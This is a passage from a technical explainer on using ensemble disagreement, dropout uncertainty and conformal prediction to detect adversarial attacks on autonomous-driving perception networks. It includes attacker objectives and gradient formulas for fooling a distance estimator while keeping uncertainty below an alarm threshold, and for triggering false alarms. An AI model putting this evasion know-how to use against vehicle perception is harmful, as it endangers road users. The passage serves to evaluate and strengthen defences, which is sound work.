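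Averaging also limits the effect of the attack. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, the first network alone would give a time to collision of 5.5 s, and the emergency system would warn the driver without braking. The ensemble's mean gives 4.4 s, which is below the 5.0 s threshold for braking. The median of the three distance estimates, 15.4 m, would be closer still.

### Noise in the data and uncertainty about the model

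The two terms of the variance estimate different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and the members' own variances estimate it. For example, if a distant car covers only a few pixels, several distances fit the image about equally well, and more training would not settle which is right. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, and it comes from having too little data to determine the network's weights. Several networks can then fit the training data equally well but make different predictions on a new image, and their disagreement estimates this uncertainty.

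Either estimate can be wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* notes that members with highly correlated solutions produce a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. An attack can also change the variances σᵢ², because the networks compute them from the same perturbed image.

For a sign label, each member outputs a probability for every class c. If p̄ is the average of the members' probabilities, the predictive entropy is

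H(p̄) = − Σ p̄(c) log p̄(c)

where the sum runs over the classes. It is zero when the ensemble gives one class all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Like the total variance, it combines both kinds of uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual members leaves the mutual information between the label and the model's weights:

I = H(p̄) − (1/m) Σ H(pᵢ)

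The mutual information is high only when individual members are confident but disagree. In the following examples, three networks choose between "stop" and "speed limit" for a stop sign, and the results are in bits.

| Probability of "stop" | Predictive entropy | Mean entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
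| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

An ambiguous sign could produce the first row, and an attack on one ensemble member could produce the second. Mutual information distinguishes the two cases, but predictive entropy hardly does. In the third row, all the members are confidently wrong, and neither measure gives a warning.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, point out that mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so an attack that makes the averaged prediction confident lowers both. Ordinary attacks on classifiers tend to do this as a side effect, because raising the probability of one wrong class concentrates the distribution. Smith and Gal also show that the variance of the members' probabilities, a simpler and common measure, approximates mutual information up to a constant factor.

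### Monte Carlo dropout

Training and storing several networks takes a lot of compute and memory. Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of predictions from a single network instead. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. In the Monte Carlo version, engineers leave dropout on after training, run the network several times on the same image, and treat the results like the outputs of an ensemble's members.

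These runs all use the same trained weights, so they tend to vary less than separately trained networks. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a study of astronomical images, attributes the advantage of ensembles to independent initialisation and training, which encourage the members to reach different solutions.

Smith and Gal looked for gaps in dropout's uncertainty by mapping handwritten digits onto a plane and generating an image for each point. In some regions far from any real digit, the network was confident about meaningless images. A small ensemble of dropout networks, each with different initial weights, removed some of these gaps.

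*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) compared the methods on MUAD, a set of synthetic street scenes. An ensemble of four networks did better than dropout with ten runs on most metrics, but its probabilities were less well calibrated than a single network's. The comparison did not include attacks.

Both methods multiply the computation for each frame. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Collaborative Object Detection Under Adversarial Attacks*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider this impractical for time-critical driving tasks. OpenPilot's lane model has only 50 milliseconds per frame. An ensemble could meet that limit by running its members in parallel, but this requires more hardware in the car.

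### Why an attack might raise disagreement

The case for using disagreement as an alarm rests on an argument like this:

1. The attacker fits the perturbation to some members of the ensemble but not to all of them.
2. The perturbed image is unlike the training data, and separately trained networks make different errors on such images.
3. The outputs of the attacked members therefore move away from those of the others, and disagreement rises above its normal level.

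The attacker's access determines how many ensemble members they can fit the perturbation to. Someone who can extract one network's weights from a car can probably extract the others too, and can then attack all the members at once. The assumption that the perturbation is not fitted to every member is more realistic for an attacker who has only a substitute network. Their perturbation is not fitted to any member, so its effect on each depends on how well it transfers. Such an attacker can make transfer more likely by using several substitutes. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) cites earlier work in which an image that fooled five networks was more likely to fool a sixth.

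Smith and Gal base the claim about unfamiliar images on the hypothesis that natural images occupy a small region of the space of all possible images, and that an attack pushes an image out of this region. Their experiments with blends of two digits support part of this hypothesis. Mutual information peaked between the digits when they blended the pixels directly, which gives unnatural images, but stayed roughly constant when they generated realistic, ambiguous digits. Entropy rose in both cases.

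A blend of two digits is visibly odd, though, while an adversarial perturbation can be too small to notice. Huang and colleagues object that detectors based on this hypothesis are ineffective against imperceptible perturbations. An ensemble cannot directly detect that an image is unfamiliar, because it does not compare the image with its training data. It gives a warning only if its members disagree.

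### How attacks transfer between members

Partial transfer has a surprising effect on disagreement. Suppose that a perturbation adds Δ to the estimates of k of the m members and leaves the others at the true distance. Then

error of the mean = kΔ / m

disagreement = Δ √(k(m − k)) / m

With three members and Δ = 7 m, moving one member gives an error of 2.3 m and a disagreement of 3.3 m. Moving two members doubles the error to 4.7 m, but the disagreement stays at 3.3 m. If all three move by the same amount, the disagreement falls to zero.

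With the example's alarm threshold, an attacker can shift the outputs of two of the three members by up to 3 m without setting off the alarm. A 3 m shift makes the mean wrong by 2 m, the largest error that still counts as tolerable. To cause a larger error without setting off the alarm, the attacker has to shift all three outputs.

Adding members does not necessarily make the alarm safer. If an attack shifts the estimates of four members of a five-member ensemble by 3.5 m, σ is just under 1.5 m but the mean is wrong by 2.8 m. The one correct member has too little weight to raise the alarm. An alarm based on the largest gap between any two members would avoid this problem, but a single unreliable member could then cause more false alarms.

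The value of disagreement as a warning therefore depends heavily on how often attacks transfer between networks, and much of the evidence is unfavourable to ensembles. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes transfer to features that help a network classify images correctly but that small perturbations can easily change. Networks trained on the same kind of data tend to learn similar features of this kind, so a perturbation that exploits them in one network also works on others. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues estimated that the perturbations that fool a network span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two different models share a significant fraction of it.

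*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) contains the most relevant experiment for a standard deep ensemble, because two of its networks were copies of the same image classifier that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the training examples. The attacks that were best at fooling the original network appeared to transfer less well to others. An iterative attack fooled its target in over 99% of cases, while FGSM fooled its target least often. If this pattern holds generally, a carefully optimised attack on one ensemble member should produce more disagreement than a crude one.

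Whether ensemble members disagree also depends on the attacker's goal. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that attacks aiming for any wrong label transfer much better than attacks aiming for a particular one. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), another survey, cites a large study in which attacks aiming for a particular label did not transfer between architectures at all. When an attack aiming for any wrong label transfers, two networks can still give a stop sign different wrong labels, which would raise mutual information. If the aim is to hide the sign, there is only one wrong answer, so members that make the error agree. Distance estimates are closer to the hidden sign case, because an error can only be too long or too short.

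Giving the members different architectures should reduce transfer somewhat. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) cites research that found more transfer between models with similar architectures and between models with high test accuracy. The second finding is a problem because engineers want every member to be accurate.

Using different architectures may not stop a determined attacker. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) computed attacks on networks trained to be slightly resistant to perturbations, and these attacks transferred well even between convolutional networks and transformers. Varying the training task may work better. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found poor transfer between networks that had learned from labels and networks trained with other objectives, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image. Its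 experiments used small photographs, so it is unclear whether an ensemble of distance estimators would benefit as much.

### Detection when the attacker ignores the alarm

The easiest test for an uncertainty alarm is an attack that tries only to make the output wrong, and early results were encouraging. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) tested Bayesian neural networks, which use a probability distribution over the weights instead of fixed values. The networks were uncertain about attacked images, much as they were about images with random noise. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) cites other work with similar findings.

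Smith and Gal tested Monte Carlo dropout on photographs of cats and dogs, using 20 runs per image. They mixed attacked images with clean and noisy ones and measured how well uncertainty separated the attacked images from the rest. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen image from the other group, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The results for their smaller perturbation budget were:

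| Attack | Attacks that changed the label | AUC, predictive entropy | AUC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 56% | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| Iterative | 90% | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Iterative with momentum | 92% | 0.048 | 0.657 |

Mutual information was moderately useful for detecting the iterative attacks. Using high entropy as the warning sign did far worse than chance because the network was more confident about attacked images than about ordinary ones. Flagging unusually low entropy would have given an AUC of 0.929 against the iterative attack, so a change in either direction can reveal an attack.

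In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that errors in Smith and Gal's code had inflated these figures. Among other errors, the code cropped the noisy images incorrectly and applied a function twice to the network's output. As a result, the network accepted noisy images and rejected clean and attacked ones. After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, detection was no better than random, even for attacks that targeted accuracy alone, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy.

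They then tested four kinds of Bayesian network, including dropout and a much more exact method that is practical only for small networks. PGD defeated detection in all four. They also note that Rawat and colleagues had tried only weak FGSM attacks on handwritten digits. Grosse, Smith and colleagues had already shown in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018), using a different kind of classifier, that confidence and uncertainty can both look normal when the output is wrong.

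Feng and colleagues did not test deep ensembles, whose members may differ more than repeated runs of one network. Their work removes much of the evidence for uncertainty alarms in general but does not settle how well ensembles would do. Some evidence suggests that the type of attack matters. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) found that measures of model uncertainty did worse than other measures at detecting FGSM but best at detecting PGD. Differences in how well the attacks transfer between models could explain this, since an attack that affects all plausible models in the same way produces little disagreement.

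The most detailed results on street scenes come from semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a label such as road, car or pedestrian. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, computed the entropy of a single network's output at each pixel and averaged it over the image. They combined this average with other summary figures to train a simple classifier that separates clean images from attacked ones. They trained the classifier on one kind of attack and tested it on others. Because the method uses only one network, it measures that network's confidence rather than disagreement between networks.

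The detectors reached at best 96.89% accuracy on an attack that erased pedestrians, even though the attack mislabeled only about 15% of pixels. They did worse against an iterative attack that aimed for any wrong label. That attack produced large areas with the same wrong label and low entropy, so predictions on a strongly attacked image could look more certain than those on a clean one.

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) extended the tests to five networks, including two transformers. Detection accuracy averaged 89.36% over all attacks and networks. The transformers were often harder to attack, but attacks on them were harder to detect.

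These accuracies are somewhat optimistic. The researchers report the result for each attack at the threshold that worked best, but an engineer would have to choose a threshold without knowing which attack to expect. The researchers also assume that the attacker has no access to the detector.

### False alarms on the road

A detector with 89.36% accuracy could raise many false alarms. If the test set were half clean and half attacked, and the detector made the same number of errors on each half, about one clean image in ten would trigger the alarm. Both segmentation papers also measure detection with the false alarm rate fixed at 5% of clean images. This rate is common in research, but at 20 frames a second it would produce an average of one false alarm per second.

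Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. If errors in different frames were independent, five consecutive false alarms would occur less than once in 40 hours of driving. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever causes an error in one frame is likely to cause one in the next.

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran five object detectors on stop signs, mostly in simulation, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the detectors' probabilities. Poor light from fog or a low sun harmed performance the most, and objects blocking the view increased disagreement. They call some of these conditions adversarial, but they mean obstructions and vandalism, not perturbations optimised against the detectors. An alarm based on disagreement therefore cannot identify the cause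 by itself.

Their method also can't flag a hidden sign that all five detectors miss. It replaces any probability below 0.20 with zero. If one detector finds the sign with probability 0.9 and the other four miss it, the standard deviation is 0.36. If all five miss it, the standard deviation is zero, the same as on a road with no sign.

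## Attacks that target the uncertainty estimate

Most attacks in the detection experiments so far were designed only to make the output wrong. An attacker who knows about the alarm can also optimize the attack to keep the ensemble's spread low or to raise it.

### Two opposite goals

The first goal is a wrong distance with low uncertainty. Let μ(x + δ) and σ(x + δ) be the ensemble's mean and total standard deviation on the perturbed image, and let τ be the alarm threshold. An attacker who wants a collision tries to

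maximise μ(x + δ) subject to σ(x + δ) ≤ τ and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If an error in either direction will do, the attacker maximises |μ(x + δ) − d| instead, where d is the true distance.

The second goal is high uncertainty on a harmless scene:

maximise σ(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If the car brakes or hands control to the driver whenever the uncertainty estimate σ exceeds a threshold τ, an attack that pushes σ above τ triggers that response needlessly, even if the distance estimate stays correct.

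Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) call attacks that lower the uncertainty estimate overconfidence attacks and those that raise it underconfidence attacks in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. Their definitions do not depend on whether the output is correct, so an overconfidence attack can also hide an existing error. For example, if an ensemble misjudges the distance to an unusual trailer but reports appropriately high uncertainty, the attacker only has to lower that uncertainty.

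For the car at 15 m, with each member's own standard deviation still 0.5 m, the two goals could produce these results:

| Goal | Estimates (m) | Mean (m) | Disagreement (m) | Total σ (m) | Alarm (σ > 1.5 m)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong distance, close agreement | 22.1, 22.0, 21.9 | 22.0 | 0.08 | 0.51 | no |
| Wrong distance, loose agreement | 23.7, 22.0, 20.3 | 22.0 | 1.39 | 1.48 | no |
| High uncertainty | 13.1, 15.0, 16.9 | 15.0 | 1.55 | 1.63 | yes |

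In the first row the error is 7 m, yet σ is slightly lower than the 0.53 m on the clean image. The 2σ interval runs from 21.0 to 23.0 m and excludes the car's real distance. As with the single attacked network earlier, an estimate of 22 m would make the emergency system warn the driver but not brake. The second row shows that the attacker does not need close agreement, because the alarm stays off for disagreement of up to 1.41 m.

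### Gradients through the mean and variance

An attacker with access to the weights can differentiate both the ensemble's mean and its variance (the formula that adds the members' own variances to their disagreement). With respect to the image's colour values, the gradients are

∇μ = (1/m) Σ ∇μᵢ

∇σ² = (1/m) Σ ∇σᵢ² + (2/m) Σ (μᵢ − μ) ∇μᵢ

The second formula contains no ∇μ because the deviations μᵢ − μ sum to zero. To lower the variance, the attacker reduces estimates above the mean and raises those below it.

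Gradient methods handle a penalty more easily than a constraint, so the attacker can instead

maximise μ − λ · max(0, σ² − τ²)

While σ is above the threshold, and if the members' own variances stay fixed, the total gradient weights each ∇μᵢ by (1 − 2λ(μᵢ − μ))/m. The earlier attack on one member gave estimates of 22.0, 15.4 and 15.1 m. With λ = 0.1 per metre, the three weights are in the ratio 0.10 : 1.42 : 1.48, so the next step mostly raises the two estimates that are still nearly correct.

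Too strong a penalty on the spread works against the attacker, because the members also agree when all their estimates are correct. Once λ exceeds about 0.11, the first weight turns negative, which pulls the 22.0 m estimate back towards the truth. An attacker can avoid this by first making the output wrong and only then reducing the spread.

These calculations are routine. Gillis and Xu (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, derive exact formulas for passing gradients through an ensemble's mean and variance so that engineers can train on them, and an attacker needs the same derivatives. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, go further and let the attacker choose a whole target distribution. If the target is a normal distribution centred on 22 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the ensemble's output is also treated as normal, their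 objective amounts to minimising

log σ² + ((22 − μ)² + 0.25) / σ²

Apart from the added 0.25, this is the loss that trained each member, with a false distance in place of the true one.

### The cost of moving every member

A perturbation usually shifts each network's estimate less when it has to shift several at once. In the earlier linear example, an attacker could shift one network's estimate by 5.9 m. Suppose three such networks have independent random weights of the same typical size. The best perturbation for their mean follows the signs of the averaged weights, which are about √3 times smaller than the individual weights. Each estimate then moves by about 3.4 m. With ten networks, the shift is 1.9 m, just inside the 2 m tolerance.

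The attacker can recover the full 5.9 m by multiplying ε by √m, where m is the number of ensemble members. The members' estimates also shift by almost the same amount, because each shift is the sum of very many small contributions. Their disagreement would rise by only a few centimetres, even if the attack did not penalise it. In this model, adding independent members means the attacker needs a larger perturbation, but it does not make the attack easier to detect from disagreement. Real members tend to learn similar features, so the necessary increase in ε is probably smaller.

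### Experiments on keeping uncertainty low

Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), including one by Feinman and colleagues that uses Monte Carlo dropout. That detector flags an image if the network's outputs vary too much over repeated runs (30 in these tests). On handwritten digits, it caught 96% of attacks by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and another early method, with a false alarm rate under 1%. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector, it caught 75% on digits and 95% on small colour photographs.

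Their first attempt to evade it combined the classifier and detector into one function, but the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. The cause was numerical. The uncertainty is computed from probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, and the optimiser could not find a suitable balance between its objectives. Carlini and Wagner then sampled several fixed networks with different dropout patterns and minimised

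Σⱼ max( max over i ≠ t of Zⱼ(x′)ᵢ − Zⱼ(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Zⱼ(x′)ᵢ is network j's raw score for class i, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and κ is the lead t should have over other labels. The formula has no term for uncertainty, but the variance is still low if every sampled network strongly favours the same wrong label. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Evading the dropout defence required larger perturbations. On digits, the average L2 norm rose from 2.05 to 3.68, where people could begin to notice the changes. On photographs it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, and the changes remained imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken. However, an attacker did not need the exact weights, since attacks computed on a substitute network trained on different digits transferred 90% of the time.

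Ledda and colleagues tested deep ensembles of five networks, dropout and a single-network method on small photographs. Their main attacks used 150 steps of PGD with L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. One minimised the variance directly. Another, the stabilising attack, raised the probability of the class already most likely, which lowered both variance and entropy. At the largest budget, the ensemble's variance fell to the order of 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for dropout. They concluded that deep ensembles were the least robust method in the study, but suggested that more members might help. The practical difference may be small, because a variance of 10⁻⁴ could already be far below any useful alarm threshold.

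They also mixed 600 images of familiar classes with 900 of unfamiliar classes and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. Without an attack, the ensemble was correctly more uncertain about the unfamiliar images. With a large enough attack budget, it was less uncertain about them than about the familiar ones, so a system that discarded the most uncertain images would have discarded familiar ones first. This resembles the case of the misjudged trailer.

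When an attack also has to change the label, uncertainty tends to rise and then fall. *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples* (2021) shows this for one handwritten digit, whose label changed from 6 to 4 at the fourth step. Further steps reduced the uncertainty while the label stayed wrong. An experimenter who stops at the first wrong label may therefore measure the attack when it is easiest to detect. Distance estimation has no class boundaries, so the same pattern may not appear there.

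Ordinary attacks often lower entropy, and this also happens in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found lower entropy on attacked images than on clean ones in most of the 16 datasets tested.

### Raising uncertainty on a harmless scene

Creating false uncertainty can require a smaller change than causing a dangerous error. In the example, moving one estimate down 1.7 m and another up 1.7 m is enough to trigger the alarm, while causing the dangerous error required moving all three by about 7 m. The attacker can also leave the estimates alone and raise the variances that the ensemble members predict. If the members agree exactly, the gradient of their disagreement is zero, but starting from a random perturbation usually solves this.

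The linear model suggests that diversity among the networks makes it harder for an attacker to shift all their estimates together but easier to cause false alarms. If the networks are independent, an attacker with the original budget could widen the gap between two estimates by about √2 × 5.9, or 8.3 m, and a gap of about 3.5 m is enough to trigger the alarm. The gap is much harder to widen when the networks respond to perturbations in the same way.

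There is less experimental evidence on this goal, which Ledda and colleagues left for future work. Feng and colleagues attacked Bayesian networks meant to reject unfamiliar images, such as clothing among handwritten digits. The attacks made the networks reject mainly the familiar images. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) lowered a classifier's confidence in its correct answers and raised its confidence in the wrong ones, without changing any of its predicted labels. Even small perturbations severely damaged several popular uncertainty estimates.

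For a single classifier, *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) found that underconfidence is harder to cause than overconfidence. Raising the score of one wrong class makes the network wrong and confident, but causing underconfidence requires lowering the top probability without letting another class become dominant. This may not apply to ensembles that estimate distance, where the attacker only needs to push the members' estimates apart.

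The harm from an attack that raises the uncertainty estimate depends on how the car responds to high uncertainty. If it brakes hard, the attacker gains some control over the brakes. Increasing the following distance is less dangerous but gives less protection when perception really is wrong. Conformal methods face a similar problem, because an attacker can try to enlarge their prediction sets.

### Training for diversity and training on attacks

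Diversity training adds a penalty to the loss when an ensemble's members are too similar. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) penalises correlations between the weights of object detectors. The paper tests this on images of stop signs with a digital version of the redesigned patch from Wang and colleagues (2023). The penalty alone reduced the attack's success rate from 70.5% to 61.3%. Strengthening the penalty helped at first, but the benefit levelled off while accuracy on clean images fell sharply. Networks with different weights can still behave alike, because they can learn the same features in different ways.

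A fixed ensemble has little protection against attacks that average over its members, because an attacker with the weights can compute the average gradient exactly. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) describes attacks that average the members' probabilities, raw scores or losses, and newer ones that adjust each member's influence during the attack. Diversity among the members can increase the perturbation needed to fool them all, but accurate distance estimators will still respond in partly similar ways, because their estimates must all increase when the car ahead looks smaller.

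In adversarial training, each member learns to give the right output on attacked images. This defense does not rely on randomness or secrecy, so an attacker cannot bypass it by averaging. If the training makes every member less sensitive to perturbations, their average becomes less sensitive too.

The main weakness of adversarial training is limited generalisation. Wu and colleagues trained a single detector on stop signs with patches, and four stop-sign attacks then succeeded against it 9% to 19% of the time, slightly less often than against AdROD (15% to 22%). On cars with patches, however, attacks on the adversarially trained detector succeeded 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 25% to 29% for AdROD. For distance estimates, Chen and colleagues had already found that training on a mixture of attacks made faraway cars appear much too close.

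Training for correct outputs does not directly train the uncertainty estimate. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier method that trains on images chosen to make the network's confidence as misleading as possible. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) applies adversarial training to a network that outputs an amount of evidence for each class. Low total evidence means high uncertainty. The paper proves that if an attack changes the logarithm of each class's evidence by at most ρ, the total changes by at most a factor of e^ρ. With ρ = 0.1, an attacker could raise the total by at most 10.5%. The result is useful only if training keeps ρ small, and the proof does not bound ρ for a given ε.

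Certified defences give a stronger guarantee because they cover every perturbation within a stated bound, including any that an attacker finds by averaging. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines a certified defence with an ensemble whose members train with different amounts of Gaussian noise. Feng and colleagues note that such guarantees cover only perturbations much smaller than those in the usual experimental tests.

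### New random members for every frame

AdROD keeps part of the ensemble secret by generating new detectors for each frame. For each new detector, a generator network takes a random vector and outputs a small change to the weights of a fixed base detector. The same vector determines how the system shuffles the pixels within each 4 × 4 block of the image. Training adapts each generated detector to its own shuffling. The patch attack succeeded 19.5% of the time against weight changes and shuffling together, compared with 49.8% against shuffling alone.

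The version that runs all the time uses ten generated detectors and computes the variance of their objectness scores at each possible object position. It accepts confident detections. An attack may have hidden an object from only some detectors, so the system also accepts less confident detections at the ten positions with the highest variance, which helps it recover hidden objects instead of just raising an alarm. It then adds the base detector's detections from the unshuffled image.

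Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything except the random vectors. This attacker averages the loss over the base detector and a set of generated detectors to find a patch that works on most of them. The table shows results for an attacker who has the generator but no record of previously generated weights. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Detectors in the attacker's average | Success against base detector alone | Success against AdROD | Ratio |
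|---|---|---|---|
| Base only | 72.8% | 19.5% | 27% |
| Base and 2 generated | 62.1% | 25.7% | 41% |
| Base and 10 generated | 22.2% | 15.3% | 69% |

Averaging did not defeat AdROD in these tests. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower success rate with ten detectors to the difficulty of finding one patch that works on so many. The ratios suggest that the base detector was the main obstacle, which is less reassuring. AdROD keeps most of the base detector's correct detections, so a patch usually has to fool both it and the generated detectors. The patch optimised on ten generated detectors mostly failed against the base detector, but when it succeeded there, it seems to have beaten AdROD about two-thirds of the time.

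An attacker who gave the base detector more weight in the average might therefore do better. The ratios are only suggestive, since they are valid only if nearly every attack that succeeded against AdROD also succeeded against the base detector. The signs that the weaker patch still hid may also have been unusually easy to hide.

A second attack added a penalty for disagreement between the generated detectors, but the penalty made the attack less successful against AdROD at every strength. This fits the problem with strong penalties described earlier, because detectors also agree when they all see the sign. Neither attack directly targeted the generated detector with the highest score, although one confident detection can be enough to recover the sign. For random models in general, Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the average prediction, which is usually a stronger attack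 than averaging each model's gradients.

AdROD also did well outdoors against a printed patch that was not adapted to it. As a car approached from 20 m, the patch hid the sign from AdROD in 2.5% of frames on average. In a separate test with a different camera and a car at 20 km/h, AdROD reduced the attack's success rate from 75.9% without a defence to 31.0%.

The protection reduced the frame rate on an embedded computer from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second, so a car travelling at 14 m/s would move 2.6 m between frames. A faster version starts the ensemble only after a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames. It averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack, but it can miss a sign that the patch hides from the start. Neither version addresses attacks that create false objects, and the rule that keeps detections with high disagreement might help such attacks.

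### What a fair test must include

If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first adaptive attack, the dropout detector would have seemed fairly effective. A failed attack is good evidence for a defence only if the experimenters made a serious effort to find a stronger one. Drawing on their recommendations and the later experiments, a fair test of an uncertainty alarm should meet these conditions:

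1. The attacker knows every member's weights and the alarm's formula and threshold. If the system uses random members, the attacker knows how it generates them and averages over fresh draws. The same applies to other random alarms, such as *USAD* (2026), which measures how a network's internal features vary when small random noise is added to the image.
2. The experimenters use a strong iterative attack with several starting points and objectives. These should include penalties of different strengths, a two-stage attack, and one aimed at whichever member is hardest to fool. They keep the wrong output with the lowest uncertainty, not the first wrong output they find.
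3. They report success over a range of budgets. If success does not approach 100% when the budget is very large, the optimiser is probably failing. A drop in success after adding more steps or sampled networks also needs investigation.
4. They test both goals, including false alarms on harmless scenes.
5. They set the threshold on clean images before the attack and report false alarms alongside detections. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting detection at a 1% false alarm rate, which is stricter than the 5% in the segmentation tests but still too high for continuous driving.
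6. They test on realistic driving images. For physical attacks, they follow the car's whole approach and measure whether it still brakes in time.

The most important result is how often a dangerous error occurs without an alarm. Separate figures for accuracy and detection can hide this. Suppose an alarm catches 90 of 100 attacks. If the ten it misses change the estimated distance by only half a metre, the car may be safe, but if they resemble the 7 m error in the example, the alarm has missed the most dangerous attacks.

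## What conformal prediction guarantees and how attacked inputs break it

An ensemble's standard deviation σ does not guarantee how often the true distance lies within 2σ of the estimate. Conformal prediction provides this guarantee for its own interval by replacing the multiplier of 2 with one computed from labelled examples. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, but it depends on an assumption that an attacker can violate.

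### From calibration scores to an interval

Split conformal prediction, the most common version, works with any network that engineers have already trained. It has four steps:

1. Hold some labelled images out of training. These form the calibration set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is larger the worse a candidate answer y fits the network's output for image x. For distances, a natural choice is s = |y − μ(x)| / σ(x), the error in units of the reported spread.
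3. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration images and sort the scores. The threshold q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of misses.
4. For a new image, report every answer whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 1.8, the prediction set is the interval from μ − 1.8σ to μ + 1.8σ.

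For sign labels, a common score is one minus the probability the network gives the label. A threshold of 0.8 then admits every label with a probability of at least 0.2, which could be one label, several or none.

The guarantee comes from ranking the score of the new image's true answer together with the 99 calibration scores. If the examples are exchangeable (reordering them would not change their joint distribution), the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability. For other values of n, rounding up in step 3 makes the probability at least 1 − α.

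The guarantee does not depend on the network's accuracy. A poor network has large calibration scores, so its intervals are wide, but they still contain the truth 90% of the time. The number of calibration images, n, limits the coverage that can be guaranteed, because α cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 99 images, the highest coverage is 99%, which requires setting the threshold to the largest calibration score.

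### Average coverage and coverage on one image

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that the 90% is an average over all the images the system might meet. Suppose the lead car is nearby in 80% of images, where the interval contains its distance 95% of the time, and far away in the other 20%, where the interval contains it only 70% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though a driver following a distant car gets only 70%.

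The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration images. An unlucky set of 99 gives a threshold that is too low, and the system keeps that threshold for as long as it is in use. If the examples are independent, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. A larger calibration set reduces this variation but does not improve coverage for the distant cars.

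For any one image, the interval either contains the true distance or does not. An attacker could exploit this without changing any pixels by waiting for the kind of scene in which the interval usually misses the true distance.

### Why an attacker breaks the rank argument

The proof needs three premises:

1. The engineers fix the network and the score before they see the calibration examples.
2. The new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples.
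3. The system compares the new score with the threshold from those examples.

An attacker who alters the test image violates only the second premise. The attacker searches the allowed perturbations for one that gives the true answer a high score. Nobody did this to the calibration images, so the new score tends to rank near the top. If the attacker can always push it above all 99 calibration scores, it ranks 100th every time instead of once in a hundred, and coverage is zero. The attacker doesn't need to know the calibration images or the threshold.

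Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, expresses the loss of coverage in terms of score distributions. Let F(s) be the proportion of images whose true answer has a score of at most s, and let q be the threshold. Coverage is F_clean(q) on ordinary images, which is about 1 − α, and F_attacked(q) on attacked ones. Coverage falls when an attack pushes the true answers' scores above q, which stays fixed. An attack that doesn't change the true answer's score doesn't reduce coverage, however much it changes the image.

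### When the interval still contains the car

The table applies the threshold of 1.8 to the car at 15 m, using the ensemble's outputs from the earlier examples.

| Image | Mean (m) | σ (m) | Score of 15 m | Interval (m) | Contains 15 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 0.53 | 0 | 14.1 to 15.9 | yes |
| One member attacked | 17.5 | 3.22 | 0.8 | 11.7 to 23.3 | yes |
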